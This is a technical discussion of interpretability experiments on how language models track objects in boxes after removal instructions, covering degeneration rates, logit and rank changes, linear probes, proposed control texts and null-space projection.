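On these numbers, the model leaves out the pill in 30% of items even without an operation. Adding a removal of any kind raises the rate by 0.10. Naming the pill in the removal raises it by a further 0.16, and only this increase is evidence of global removal. If the rates in the first two rows were both 0.02, the increase from naming the pill would be 0.54, and nearly all the omissions would count as evidence of global removal.

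The fourth row shows how global the removal is. Removing the pill from the queried box raises the rate by 0.40 compared with removing the clock. Removing the pill from the other box raises it by 0.16, or 40% as much. Purely local removal would give 0% and purely global removal 100%. Like the degeneration rate, this percentage describes answers, not the strength of the underlying suppression.

The four versions should use the same 300 descriptions, so that the experimenter can compare the answers item by item. If removing the pill instead of the clock makes the model drop the pill in 60 items and bring it back in 12, the net change is 48 of 300 items, or 0.16, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. With separate sets of items, the margin would be about 0.08.

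#### What the published scores can replace

Other results from Tang and colleagues give a rough baseline. On items with a single removal and unique objects, CodeLlama-13B gave many incorrect lists, mostly with extra objects rather than missing ones. It left out only about 17% of the correct objects, none of which the removal had named. This is the closest published equivalent to the version that removes the clock, and it is well below the 56% rate in the same-name scenario. This baseline is probably too low, though, because many of those boxes contained a single object, and a list of one is easier to complete.

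The scores for the three scenarios also allow an internal comparison. The share of all correct objects that the model leaves out is 1 minus recall. If the removal had no special effect on the critical object, the model should leave it out about as often as the average object, and the degeneration rate should be close to 1 minus recall. The gap is easier to picture if every queried box contains exactly two objects. The omission rate of the other object is then

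m = 2(1 − recall) − degeneration rate

| Scenario | Model | 1 − recall | Degeneration rate | m, if every box contains two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Wrong box | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Same name | CodeLlama-13B | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Same name | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Put back | CodeLlama-13B | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
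| Put back | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In all three scenarios, CodeLlama-13B left out the critical object much more often than the average object. Incomplete lists alone could explain this only if they affected the critical object in particular.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference nearly vanishes in the same-name scenario, at 0.27 against 0.25. The boxes can contain up to three objects, but the conclusion does not depend on how many they contain, since m would be 0.24 with three in every box. The rate of 0.27 is therefore weak evidence by itself that Llama-3.1-70B removes objects globally. However, erasing the remove tag brought the pill back in most of this model's failing same-name items, which is some evidence that the removal contributed to those failures.

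The internal comparison cannot replace a baseline without a removal, for two reasons. First, a model that tends to name one object and stop will leave something out in any case, and the removal may only determine which object. CodeLlama-13B's low rate of 0.06 for the other object could then be a side effect of suppressing the pill. Second, the order of the objects may matter. In Tang and colleagues' example the pill comes after the jar, and models tend to name objects in the order of the text. If the critical object is usually last, a model that stops early will omit it more often than the others, with or without a removal.

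Other studies show that the baseline depends heavily on the conditions. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Llama 7B correctly listed the contents of 97.93% of boxes that no operation had affected, and a version with extra training on arithmetic did so for 89.33%. Those items used the original wording, which allows copying, and the prompt contained two worked examples, while Tang and colleagues' main setting has neither advantage.

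Adding a short instruction to the prompt raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 28.8% to 75.2% on standard items with one operation on the queried box. Part of this gain may come from empty boxes, since the instruction tells the model how to describe them. Even so, running the three scenarios with instructions and examples could remove many unrelated errors and make the remaining omissions easier to interpret.

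### Variants that separate scope from order

The put-back scenario tests at once whether a removal affects other boxes and whether it affects later additions. The three proposed variants below test these effects separately. All three start with a peach and a clock in Box 1 and an apple in Box 0. They use the phrase "another peach" to make clear that the added peach is not the one that was removed.

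- Other box: "Remove the peach from Box 1. Put another peach into Box 0." The query is about Box 0.
- Same box: "Remove the peach from Box 1. Put another peach into Box 1." The query is about Box 1.
- Reversed: "Put another peach into Box 0. Remove the peach from Box 1." The query is about Box 0.

The queried box contains a peach in all three cases. The table shows whether a model would name the peach under each combination of scope and order.

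| How the model removes | Other box | Same box | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally, in order | yes | yes | yes |
| Locally, ignoring order | yes | no | yes |
| Globally, in order | yes | yes | no |
| Globally, ignoring order | no | no | no |

Each combination of scope and order produces a different row, so the three variants together can identify the combination. The same-box variant tests only order, because the removal and the PUT name the same box. The reversed variant tests only scope, because no addition follows the removal.

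Success on the same-box variant is weaker evidence than failure. The text describes putting a peach in Box 1 twice and removing one only once, so a model could pass by weighing the mentions for and against the peach being there, without using their order.

Each variant also needs a version without the removal, since CodeLlama-13B often fails to combine objects from the description with objects added by PUT. An unrelated operation before the query, such as putting a cup into Box 5, would make it harder for a model to succeed by relying on the last sentence.

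The reversed variant would be the most informative for Llama-3.1-70B, which almost always named the peach when the PUT came after the removal. If the model omitted the peach when those two sentences were swapped, but still named it when the text had no removal, its removal would be global and sensitive to order. If it named the peach in both orders, and also omitted objects that the text removed from the queried box, its removal would be local in these texts.

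## Measuring how far a removal lowers an object's score

An answer shows only which objects scored highest, so a degeneration rate cannot distinguish strong suppression from a weak effect that was just large enough to change the answer. Tang and colleagues therefore also measured the scores of removed objects. In most of the models they compared, removing an object from one box worsened its rank even when the question was about another box, though by less than when the question was about the same box.

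### Four matched texts

The measurement uses two pairs of texts. The table shows the first three of the seven boxes in Tang and colleagues' example.

| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queried box, control | apple, cake | banana | book | none |
| Queried box, removal | apple, cake | banana | book | Remove the apple from Box 0 |
| Other box, control | banana | apple, cake | book | none |
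| Other box, removal | banana | apple, cake | book | Remove the apple from Box 1 |

All four texts end with the same question about Box 0, and the experimenter reads the score of "apple" at the last token. Within a pair, only the removal sentence differs. Between the pairs, Box 0 and Box 1 swap contents, so the measured word and the queried box stay the same. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the control text and record the logit and rank of every object at the last token.
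2. Do the same for the text with the removal.
3. Subtract the control value from the removal value for each object. A positive logit difference means that the score rose, and a positive rank difference means that the object became less likely relative to other tokens.
4. Compare the removed object's difference with the differences of objects that the text does not remove.

In symbols, let Δz(o) be the logit of object o with the removal minus its logit without it. An estimate of the relative drop d(o, x) defined earlier is then

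d(o, x) = (mean of Δz over the other objects) − Δz(o)

Tang and colleagues define "other objects" in two ways. The body of their paper counts every object that the text does not remove, including the cake, while the appendix counts only objects outside the queried box. The cake is the right answer in the second text, and its score may respond differently to the removal, so a replication should report it separately.

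### An example in which the logit rises and the rank worsens

Here is a result that the first pair of texts could give, using invented logits. "Following" stands for non-object words that could come next, as in "Box 0 contains the following".

| Candidate | Logit without removal | Logit with removal | Change | Rank without removal | Rank with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 12.0 | 12.2 | +0.2 | 1 | 3 |
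| cake | 11.5 | 13.5 | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| banana | 10.6 | 12.4 | +1.8 | 3 | 2 |
| book | 9.8 | 11.6 | +1.8 | 4 | 4 |
| following | 9.0 | 8.8 | −0.2 | 5 | 5 |

The apple's logit rises by 0.2, but the banana's and the book's each rise by 1.8, so the apple's drops by 1.6 relative to theirs. The removal lowers the ratio of the probability of "apple" to that of "cake" from about 1.6 (e^0.5) to about 0.27 (e^−1.3).

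In the second pair, the banana is in the queried box and the apple is next door:

| Candidate | Logit without removal | Logit with removal | Change | Rank without removal | Rank with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 12.5 | 14.3 | +1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| apple | 10.4 | 11.3 | +0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| cake | 10.1 | 11.9 | +1.8 | 3 | 2 |
| book | 9.7 | 11.5 | +1.8 | 4 | 3 |

Here the relative drop is 0.9. The apple loses two ranks in both pairs, although the drop is much smaller in the second. It still loses two ranks there because the cake and the book started close behind it, so the change in rank depends on how close the other objects' scores are.

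A rise in one raw logit means little on its own, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends measuring the difference between the logits of two chosen tokens, which cancels any effect that boosts both and reveals partial effects that leave the ranking unchanged. Probabilities can hide such effects. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that going from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point but takes a logit increase of 9.22.

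For comparisons between models, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives two reasons to use scores after the softmax. Models differ in the scale of their logits, and the softmax separates a change in particular tokens from a shift in the logits of the whole vocabulary. Rank has the same advantages, and Tang and colleagues used it to compare models. It is safest to report both rank and relative logit.

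### The result for CodeLlama-13B

Tang and colleagues ran CodeLlama-13B on 500 items with a removal from the queried box and 500 with a removal from another box. Adding the removal sentence raised the logits of most objects, including some of the removed ones. Objects removed from the queried box gained least, with an average change close to zero. Objects removed from another box gained more, but significantly less than objects that were not removed. In both conditions, the removed objects therefore fell in rank relative to the others.

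After an irrelevant removal, the apple scored lower than the other objects outside the queried box. If removal were purely local, the apple should have stayed level with them, apart from any effect of naming it again.

The significance tests were two-tailed Mann-Whitney tests, which rank the values of two groups together and check whether one group's values tend to be higher. The p-values were at most 0.0001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference but does not indicate its size. The p-values may also be too small, because each text contains one removed object and several others, and if each of the others counts as a separate value, the test treats objects from the same text as independent. Averaging the other objects' values within each text and testing the 500 paired differences would be sounder.

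Tang and colleagues also clipped rank differences at ±20, so a fall from 5th place to 300th counts as 20. Clipping hardly matters for a test that uses only the order of the values, but it can shrink the averages. It could shrink them more for irrelevant removals, because those objects start further down the list, where tokens' scores are usually closer together.

### Other models and prompts

Repeating the measurement on models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families gave similar results. In most of the models, the rank worsened most for objects removed from the queried box, less for objects removed from another box, and least for objects that were not removed. Most of these differences were statistically significant.

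Code training does not seem to be the cause. Tang and colleagues list Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B as models without code in their pretraining, yet Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B still showed significantly more suppression after an irrelevant removal than for other objects. CodeLlama-13B is Llama-2-13B with further training on code, so the effect on other boxes was present before that training.

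Only Llama-2-7B showed no significant difference between irrelevantly removed objects and the rest. The model may remove objects only from the place named, or the effect may be too small or too variable for this test to detect. Items with duplicate objects could help distinguish these explanations. One exception among the smaller models is not enough to suggest that size matters.

#### What changes with two worked examples

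In the zero-shot setting, where the model receives only the text to complete, adding a removal sentence moved the other objects up the list in most models. With two worked examples in the prompt, this improvement nearly vanished and in some models reversed. Tang and colleagues suggest that the removal sentence helps a zero-shot model identify the task as one about objects in boxes. The worked examples already make this clear, so the sentence adds little.

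The three groups kept the same order when the prompt included the examples. This rules out the possibility that the removed object ranked worse in the zero-shot result only because it missed a general boost to object words. With the examples there was hardly any such boost, so something must have lowered the removed object's score.

The examples give the model no reason to prefer either rule. One contains no operations. The other removes objects from three boxes but then lists the contents of a fourth, and all the objects are unique.

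### Stronger suppression near the queried box

Models find objects partly by their position in the text, and this signal also reaches neighbouring positions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled its contribution to the logit of the object in group i as a bell curve centred on the position p that the model is looking up:

w · N(i | p, σ(p)²)

Here w is the strength of the signal and σ is its spread, which is small near the ends of a list and larger in the middle.

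Tang and colleagues checked whether suppression spreads in a similar way. They sampled 10,000 zero-shot texts for CodeLlama-13B, kept those with a correct first word, and sorted them by the position of the queried box. An irrelevant removal worsened an object's rank more when the object's box was close to the queried box than when it was far away. This difference was smaller when the queried box was in the middle of the description.

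The bell curve could explain the weaker contrast. If σ is 1, a box one step away receives 61% of the peak signal and a box three steps away receives about 1%. If σ is 3, they receive 95% and 61%, so near and far boxes differ much less. The layout of the boxes also contributes, since no box is more than three steps from Box 3, while Box 6 is six steps from Box 0.

Tang and colleagues conclude that undoing a link probably also relies on position to some extent. Objects that the text did not remove showed the same pattern, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. Part of the spread must therefore come from something other than suppression of the removed object. The useful measure is how much further the removed object's score falls than the score of an unremoved object at the same distance from the queried box.

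The spread also depends on the prompt and the model. When the prompt included two worked examples, the spread largely disappeared in CodeLlama-13B (in a sample of 7,600 texts) but was still visible in Gemma-2-9B. Worked examples may change how CodeLlama-13B handles the task, so its zero-shot mechanism may not explain its behavior with a fuller prompt.

### Why the pattern suggests graded removal

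In most of the models, the relative drop was largest for the named box but still positive for the others, which fits graded removal better than purely local or purely global removal. Tang and colleagues infer that the models also have a mechanism specific to the named box, but one too weak to overcome the global mechanism.

Two other mechanisms could produce the same averages. One is a mixture, in which the model removes the object globally in some texts and locally in others. Each removal would then be either fully global or fully local, and only the average would look graded. In that case, the relative drops after irrelevant removals should form two clusters, one near zero and one near the drop for the queried box. Under a graded mechanism, most of them would fall in between.

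A graded effect could also come from the data. Since objects are unique, the apple is never in the queried box when the removal is irrelevant. The context then gives little support for naming the apple, so there may be less to suppress. Suppose that looking up Box 0 raises the apple's logit by 4 if the apple is in Box 0 and by 1 if it is in Box 1, and that a removal cancels half of this increase whichever box it names. The apple's logit then falls by 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the effect looks graded even though the removal doesn't use the box number.

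Texts with two objects of the same name can distinguish this explanation from a truly graded mechanism. If Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill and the question is about Box 3, the pill's score gets the full increase of 4 whichever box a pill is removed from. Halving that increase would lower the score by 2 in both cases, while a graded mechanism would lower it less when the pill is removed from Box 0. Tang and colleagues report only the answers for their same-name items, so a natural extension would be to measure the logit of "pill" in the four matched versions of those items proposed earlier.

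### Ceilings and selection

An object that starts at rank 1 cannot improve, so even random changes to the scores would worsen its rank on average. The apple often starts at or near the top when it is in the queried box and lower down when it is not, so part of the gap in rank between the two conditions could come from the starting position. Logits have no such ceiling, and for CodeLlama-13B the conditions fall in the same order by logit as by rank, so the ceiling probably does not explain the whole gap. Comparing the apple only with objects that had a similar score in the control text would reduce the problem further.

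The filter for correct first words, which Tang and colleagues also applied here, may affect the two conditions differently. When the removal names the queried box, the filter excludes every item in which "apple" is still the top candidate, so an item where "apple" ranked first before the removal is included only if "apple" dropped at least one rank. The filter doesn't guarantee such a drop after an irrelevant removal, so it could exaggerate the difference between the conditions.

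The earlier comparison of correct and incorrect items is some evidence against this kind of selection, which would have made the rank worsen more in CodeLlama-13B's correct items. Instead, it worsened slightly less. The other models also showed no consistent relation between suppression and correctness, so a larger drop does not by itself predict a better answer.

### The effect of naming the object again

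"Remove the apple from Box 0" also mentions the apple, and mentioning a word can change its score whatever the sentence says about it. Tang and colleagues found that in CodeLlama-13B, the added object's logit rose after a PUT whether or not the sentence named the queried box. The logit rose less when the sentence named another box, but the object's rank improved about as much. For example, putting a watch into Box 5 makes "watch" a more likely answer to a question about Box 0, even though that answer is wrong. Results were similar with two worked examples and for Gemma-2-2B.

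They attribute this to a crude strategy of naming any object in the text or listing objects from the start. The size of the increase does not carry over to removals. A PUT usually mentions its object for the first time, which can move the word up by hundreds of ranks. Tang and colleagues clipped these differences at ±1,000 instead of ±20. The apple in a removal sentence has already appeared in the description, so mentioning it again may raise its rank much less.

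Instructions not to say a word have a related effect. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with prompts such as "do not mention" followed by a target word, and found that the instruction often made the word more likely. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the larger models, showed little or no increase. The paper's neutral texts leave out the whole instruction, just as Tang and colleagues' control texts leave out the whole removal sentence, so neither comparison can separate the effect of mentioning the word from the effect of the instruction or removal.

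To see how this affects the estimates, split the change in the apple's logit into three parts:

Δz(apple) = g + n − s

Here g is the general shift that all objects share, n is the effect of naming the apple again, and s is the suppression due to its removal. The other objects change only by g, so the apple's drop relative to them is d = s − n, which gives s = d + n. The next table shows s for different values of n, using the drops of 1.6 and 0.9 from the invented example.

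| Effect of naming alone (n) | Suppression, queried box | Suppression, other box | Other box as a share of queried box |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 67% |
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 56% |
| −0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0% |

If naming raises the score, as it does with PUT, the usual comparison understates the suppression, and removal is closer to global than it appears from the raw figures. If a second mention lowers the score by 0.9, all the apparent suppression in the other box comes from the mention, and removal is purely local. The two boxes differ by 0.7 in every row. As long as naming has the same effect in both conditions, it can make purely local removal look graded, but not purely global removal.

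### A proposed control that mentions without removing

Tang and colleagues did not compare removal sentences with sentences that name the same object and box in the same order but leave the object where it is. "Inspect the apple in Box 0" could serve as a control for "Remove the apple from Box 0".

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) provides a precedent for the design. It compares prompts that evoke a concept, tell the model to avoid it, or leave it out, using probes trained to detect the concept in the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B. When the vectors were averaged over all tokens, telling the model to avoid the concept raised the probe score by up to 0.632 over leaving the concept out, and brought it close to the score for a direct mention. At the last token, the increase under avoidance peaked in the first few layers and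 then faded, while a direct mention stayed easy to detect. Comparing avoidance only with the absent condition would have missed this difference. Probe scores measure how easily a concept can be read from the vectors, not how likely the model is to output the word, so they cannot provide a value for n.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also included prompts that told the model to avoid an unrelated concept. The equivalent here is to remove a different object. Combining the two controls gives four texts for each condition. With z for the logit of "apple" in each text, the suppression is

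s = [z(inspect apple) − z(remove apple)] − [z(inspect book) − z(remove book)]

The first bracket cancels the effect of naming the apple, and the second subtracts the general effect of changing the verb. The experimenter computes s once with the apple in the queried box and once with it in another box. The book should come from a box other than the queried one, and that box should hold at least one other object so that removing the book does not leave it empty.

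The control sentence, "Inspect the apple in Box 0", repeats the apple's location, which could strengthen the link between the apple and the box. That would inflate s, probably more when Box 0 is the queried box. A second version without a location, such as "Think about the apple", avoids the repetition but matches the removal sentence less closely. If both versions gave a clearly positive s for irrelevant removals, the suppression would be hard to explain as a side effect of the wording.

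## Probing for where the removal is recorded

The scores at the last token show that a removal counts against an object, but not where in its internal vectors the model records the removal. Tang and colleagues used probes to look for this record. At the last token, the probes could read the contents of the queried box but almost nothing about the other boxes. In the removal sentence, they could read the removal at both the object and the box number.

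### How to train a linear probe

A linear probe takes the model's vector h at one token and one layer and turns it into a probability for each possible label:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The experimenter runs the language model on many texts, stores the vectors and gives each the right label, such as "the peach is in Box 1". Training adjusts the probe's weights W and constants b until the right labels get high probabilities, while the language model stays the same. The experimenter then scores the probe on new texts.

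A good score suggests that the vectors contain the information, but a flexible probe may also have memorised its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, proposes training the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A large difference means that the score depends on the model's vectors. Belinkov (2021) notes in the survey *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to show a larger difference than more complex ones.

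Tang and colleagues trained three sets of probes on the vector at the final "the" of the query, separately for each layer. Each set has one probe for each of the 100 objects:

- Whole-world probes choose between eight labels: one for each of the seven boxes and one for "not present".
- Queried-box probes decide whether the object is in the queried box.
- Mention probes decide whether the text mentions the object at all.

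They also tried other tokens, including "contains" and the full stop after the last operation, but "the" gave the best results.

### Why the score should leave out unmentioned objects

The item used to introduce the three operations mentions nine objects. After the operations, eight are in boxes and the jar is gone. The other 91 objects never appear in the item, so a probe can get nearly all labels right by always giving the same answer.

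| Probe and constant answer | Accuracy on all 100 objects | Accuracy on the 9 mentioned objects |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world: always "not present" | 92% | 11% |
| Queried box, question about Box 1: always "no" | 97% | 67% |
| Queried box, average over all seven questions: always "no" | 99% | 87% |

Counting only mentioned objects solves the problem for the whole-world probes. It helps much less with the queried-box probes, because most mentioned objects are in some other box, so "no" is still usually right.

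*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) avoids the problem by using 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each concept, so that a constant answer scores exactly 50%. Tang and colleagues kept the natural proportions but weighted each label in training in inverse proportion to its frequency. If the peach is in the queried box in 1% of the texts, an error on one of those texts counts 99 times as much as an error on any other. This discourages constant answers, but it also makes a probe more likely to answer "yes" when the evidence is weak.

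### No table of boxes at the last token

In CodeLlama-13B, accuracy on mentioned objects stayed below 0.3 for the whole-world probes (chance is about 0.12) but came close to 0.9 for the queried-box probes (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes were also accurate, so the last token contains some information about the whole text, though that information is apparently not sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

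The whole-world result is even weaker than it looks from its distance from chance. If the vector contained the full contents of the queried box and nothing about the others, a probe could place that box's objects correctly and guess among the seven remaining labels for the rest. In the example, it would average about 25% accuracy over the seven questions. An accuracy below 0.3 therefore requires little or no information about the other six boxes.

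The score of nearly 0.9 is not enough evidence on its own, since always answering "no" would score 0.87 in the example. Tang and colleagues also report the probes' recall and precision over all 100 objects. The last column of the table can be calculated from these two scores.

| Where the probe reads | Model | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision | False detections per 100 objects in the boxes |
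|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final "the" | CodeLlama-13B | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 48 |
| Box number in the query | CodeLlama-13B | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 364 |
| Box number in an operation | CodeLlama-13B | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 194 |
| Box number in an operation | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 289 |

The first and third rows have almost the same accuracy, but the probes at the final "the" find twice as many of the objects and make a quarter as many false detections. The probes in the last two rows mostly fail to identify what the operation's box contains at that point in the text, even though the box number comes last in the sentence and the model has by then read everything that determines the answer.

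These results suggest that the model gathers the contents of a box when it is queried about that box, rather than updating a table of all the boxes as it reads. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for instructions to swap the contents of two boxes.

If the model kept a table at the last token, local removal could delete one entry from it. Without one, the removal has to take effect while the model assembles its answer. Removal could still be local if the model gathered only the removals that name the queried box.

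The failure of the whole-world probes also does not prove that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the information a vector contains from the information a linear probe can read. The vector could contain a table in a more complicated form, or the model could spread the table over many tokens, so a probe that reads only one token would miss it.

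#### Whether the removal reaches the last token

None of these scores shows whether the queried-box probes register a removal. If the question in the example were about Box 2, a probe that missed the removal would be wrong about the jar but still right about the other eight mentioned objects.

In a brief side experiment on the box task in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) found that a probe read the initial contents with an accuracy of 0.54–0.87 but the updated state with only 0.00–0.29. They concluded that the probe picks up what the text originally stated. Scoring Tang and colleagues' queried-box probes separately on removed objects would show whether those probes do the same.

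### A three-way probe for the removal sentence

To look for the remove tag itself, Tang and colleagues trained probes with the labels "does not exist", "exists" and "removed". They used one probe for each pair of box and object, so 7 boxes and 100 objects gave 700 probes at each layer. They trained one set on the vectors at the object tokens in the description and the operations, and another on the vectors at the box numbers.

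In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the right label for the pair (jar, 2) is "removed". In "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", (apple, 0) is "removed" and (apple, 1) "exists". Nearly all other pairs have the label "does not exist", so the average score over all 700 probes would be high whatever the model's vectors contained. The main score therefore counts only the pairs that the current sentence names. Always answering "does not exist" would get all of these wrong.

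By this measure, the probes were accurate at both the object and the box number, and somewhat more accurate at the box number. The signal was clearest in early layers, around layers 5 to 10, in both CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

Most errors at the object token came from MOVE operations. When the model processes "apple" in "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", it has not yet read either box number in that sentence. Tang and colleagues reason that the probe's choice between "exists" and "removed" is therefore right only half the time. Since a third of the operations are MOVEs, the expected error rate is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which would limit expected accuracy to about 0.83. The best object-token probes for Llama-3.1-70B reached about 0.84.

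Tang and colleagues also compared the probes' weights at the box number. In CodeLlama-13B, the weights for "exists" and "removed" pointed in nearly opposite directions just before layer 5, as if a removal reversed the signal that a placement sets. The training method may partly explain this. With a softmax, the gradients for the three labels always sum to zero, so if the weights for one label barely change, training pushes the other two in roughly opposite directions.

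### How the signal changes over a longer text

For CodeLlama-13B, Tang and colleagues broke down probe accuracy at layer 5 by the position of the description clause or operation in the text. Accuracy at the box number fell roughly linearly with the number of preceding operations. Accuracy at the object stayed stable, and it was almost perfect without the MOVE sentences. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast between the two positions.

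Tang and colleagues conclude that the tag at the box number weakens in longer texts. The training data may contribute to this decline. The dataset stores every text at each length from one operation to twelve, so the first operation appears twelve times as often as the last. If the probes were trained on all these versions, late operations counted for less in training. But the object-token probes had the same imbalance in their data and did not decline, so the imbalance cannot be the whole explanation unless the object-token task is much easier.

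Tang and colleagues also tested whether the tags accumulate from one sentence to the next. If the model kept a running record of "Remove the apple from Box 1. Remove the banana from Box 2," the vector at the final "2" should also encode the apple's removal from Box 1. They trained new probes at the box numbers of CodeLlama-13B, with labels that covered every pair mentioned so far. Accuracy on these pairs was close to 0.33, the level of random guessing among three labels. The model therefore seems to leave each tag in its own sentence, where attention can retrieve it later.

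The test may underestimate what the vectors contain. With the new labels, accuracy also dropped for the pair in the current sentence, which the earlier probes had decoded accurately from the same kind of vector. The vectors still contained that information, so the drop must come from the probes' training. Tang and colleagues suggest that noise from the other pairs interfered with learning. The probes could have missed weak information about earlier removals for the same reason.

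### What the word order allows

The rest of the argument about word order is reasoning from the design of the experiment, not a finding of Tang and colleagues.

In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the box number comes after "jar", so it can't affect a tag at "jar". Suppose Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and two texts differ only in which of these boxes the removal names. The texts are the same up to and including "pill" in the removal sentence, so the vectors at that token are identical in every layer. No probe at that token can distinguish the two removals, and neither can any later part of the model that reads only that token.

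The object-token probes nevertheless gave the right label for the pair (jar, 2). They could do so in two ways without reading the box number.

One possibility is that the vector at "jar" contains the jar's location from the description, which determines the object-location pair as long as each object appears only once.

The other is that the probes answer "removed" for the jar in every box. The main score would not show this, because it excludes the six boxes that the sentence does not name. The weighting of rare labels also makes this more likely. The pair (jar, 2) is so rarely "removed" that, once the text mentions removing the jar, wrongly answering "removed" is penalized less than missing a true "removed".

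The PUT sentences show that the probes can succeed in this second way. In "Put the watch into Box 1", the watch is new to the text, so nothing up to and including "watch" indicates Box 1. Yet the object-token probes were almost perfect on non-MOVE sentences, about half of which are PUTs. To classify (watch, 1) correctly at "watch", the probes have to predict "exists" for the watch in most or all boxes.

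The MOVE sentences suggest that the jar's location plays little part. If the vector at "apple" contained the apple's current box, the probe for (apple, 0) could correctly output "removed" and the probes for the other boxes could output "exists", so both named pairs would be right. The limit of about 0.83 applies only if the probes cannot decode the apple's location, and accuracy did stop near 0.83.

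This would be easy to check for removals by looking at the six boxes that the sentence does not name. If the probes at "jar" also predict "removed" for those boxes, they are reading a signal about the jar that is not linked to any box. If they predict "does not exist", the location from the description must be available at that token. Tang and colleagues plot an average over all seven boxes for the current object, but it combines all sentence types, so removals would need a separate score.

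At the box number, neither workaround is necessary, because a tag there can record the exact pair.

### A test that names the box first

In Tang and colleagues' data, the object always comes before the box number. The tag at the object might lack a box because the model tends to store a simple record, or because the box number has not yet appeared, and the data cannot distinguish these explanations. A proposed test is to reword the instruction as "From Box 2, remove the jar", so that the vector at "jar" can combine the object with the box.

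The test needs duplicate objects, since the location of a unique jar is known from the description in either wording. With a pill in both Box 0 and Box 3, the experimenter can compare these instructions and ask about Box 3:

| Instruction | Can the tag at "pill" depend on the box named? | Right answer includes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pill from Box 0 | no | yes |
| From Box 0, remove the pill | yes | yes |
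| Remove the pill from Box 3 | no | no |
| From Box 3, remove the pill | yes | no |

If the model drops the pill in the first text but keeps it in the second, the usual word order is probably a major cause of global removal. If it drops the pill in both, a probe at "pill" can help explain why. If the probe can separate the two boxes, that would indicate that the model has the box information but does not apply it. Failure to separate them would suggest that the model marks only the object, even when the text has already mentioned the box.

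The last two rows test whether the model follows the new, less common wording at all. A model that doesn't would keep the pill even after "From Box 3, remove the pill".

Another way to deal with the word order is to repeat the text. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) describes how tokens in a second copy can draw on all of the first. The second time the model processes "Remove the pill", it has already read the full instruction, including the box number. Repetition keeps the original wording, but the model may take the second copy as a new instruction to remove another pill.

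### Information that the model may not use

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is readable from the vectors. The model's later layers may never use it. Belinkov describes experiments by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who deleted grammatical properties such as parts of speech from a language model's vectors. Deleting a property that probes could read well did not always do much harm to the model's predictions.

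*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a transformer that counts objects in images. In its middle layers, changing the vectors at the objects' positions affected the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count well at the same positions, but changing those vectors no longer affected the answer.

The way a probe is trained affects the result too. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), Emneby, Yocum and Allen studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, from the vectors of Llama-2-7B. For each independent direction in the vectors, the probe's weight is

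w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is how strongly the direction varies together with the target in the sample, v is how much the direction varies overall, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight from a small chance correlation.

They tested the probes by copying the value along the probe's direction from one person's vector to another's and checking whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. The probe without a penalty predicted the birth years in its data most accurately, but copying along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as making no change. With a suitable penalty, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction chosen directly for its effect on the output.

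Tang and colleagues also trained their probes without such a penalty. The formula does not apply directly to their probes, because these choose between labels instead of predicting a number, and training of the three-way probes stopped after five passes through the data. Still, the higher accuracy at the box number does not guarantee that the model relies on the tag there. The model could answer entirely from the tag at the object, and only changing the vectors can show which tag affects the output.

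## Intervening to find which record the model uses

Tang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the record at the object or the one at the box number by deleting each record separately and having the model answer again. The removed object returned to the answer when they deleted the record at the object, but not when they deleted the one at the box number. They took this as support for global removal, because a record at the object cannot depend on which box the sentence names.

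### Deleting what a probe can read

A linear probe with weights W reads a vector h only through the product Wh. Null-space projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used to delete information such as gender from word vectors, replaces h by

h′ = (I − W⁺W)h

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The term W⁺Wh is the part of h that the probe can read, and the formula subtracts it. Since WW⁺W = W,

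Wh′ = Wh − WW⁺Wh = 0

After the projection, the probe gives the same output for every text. The projection is the smallest change to h that achieves this.

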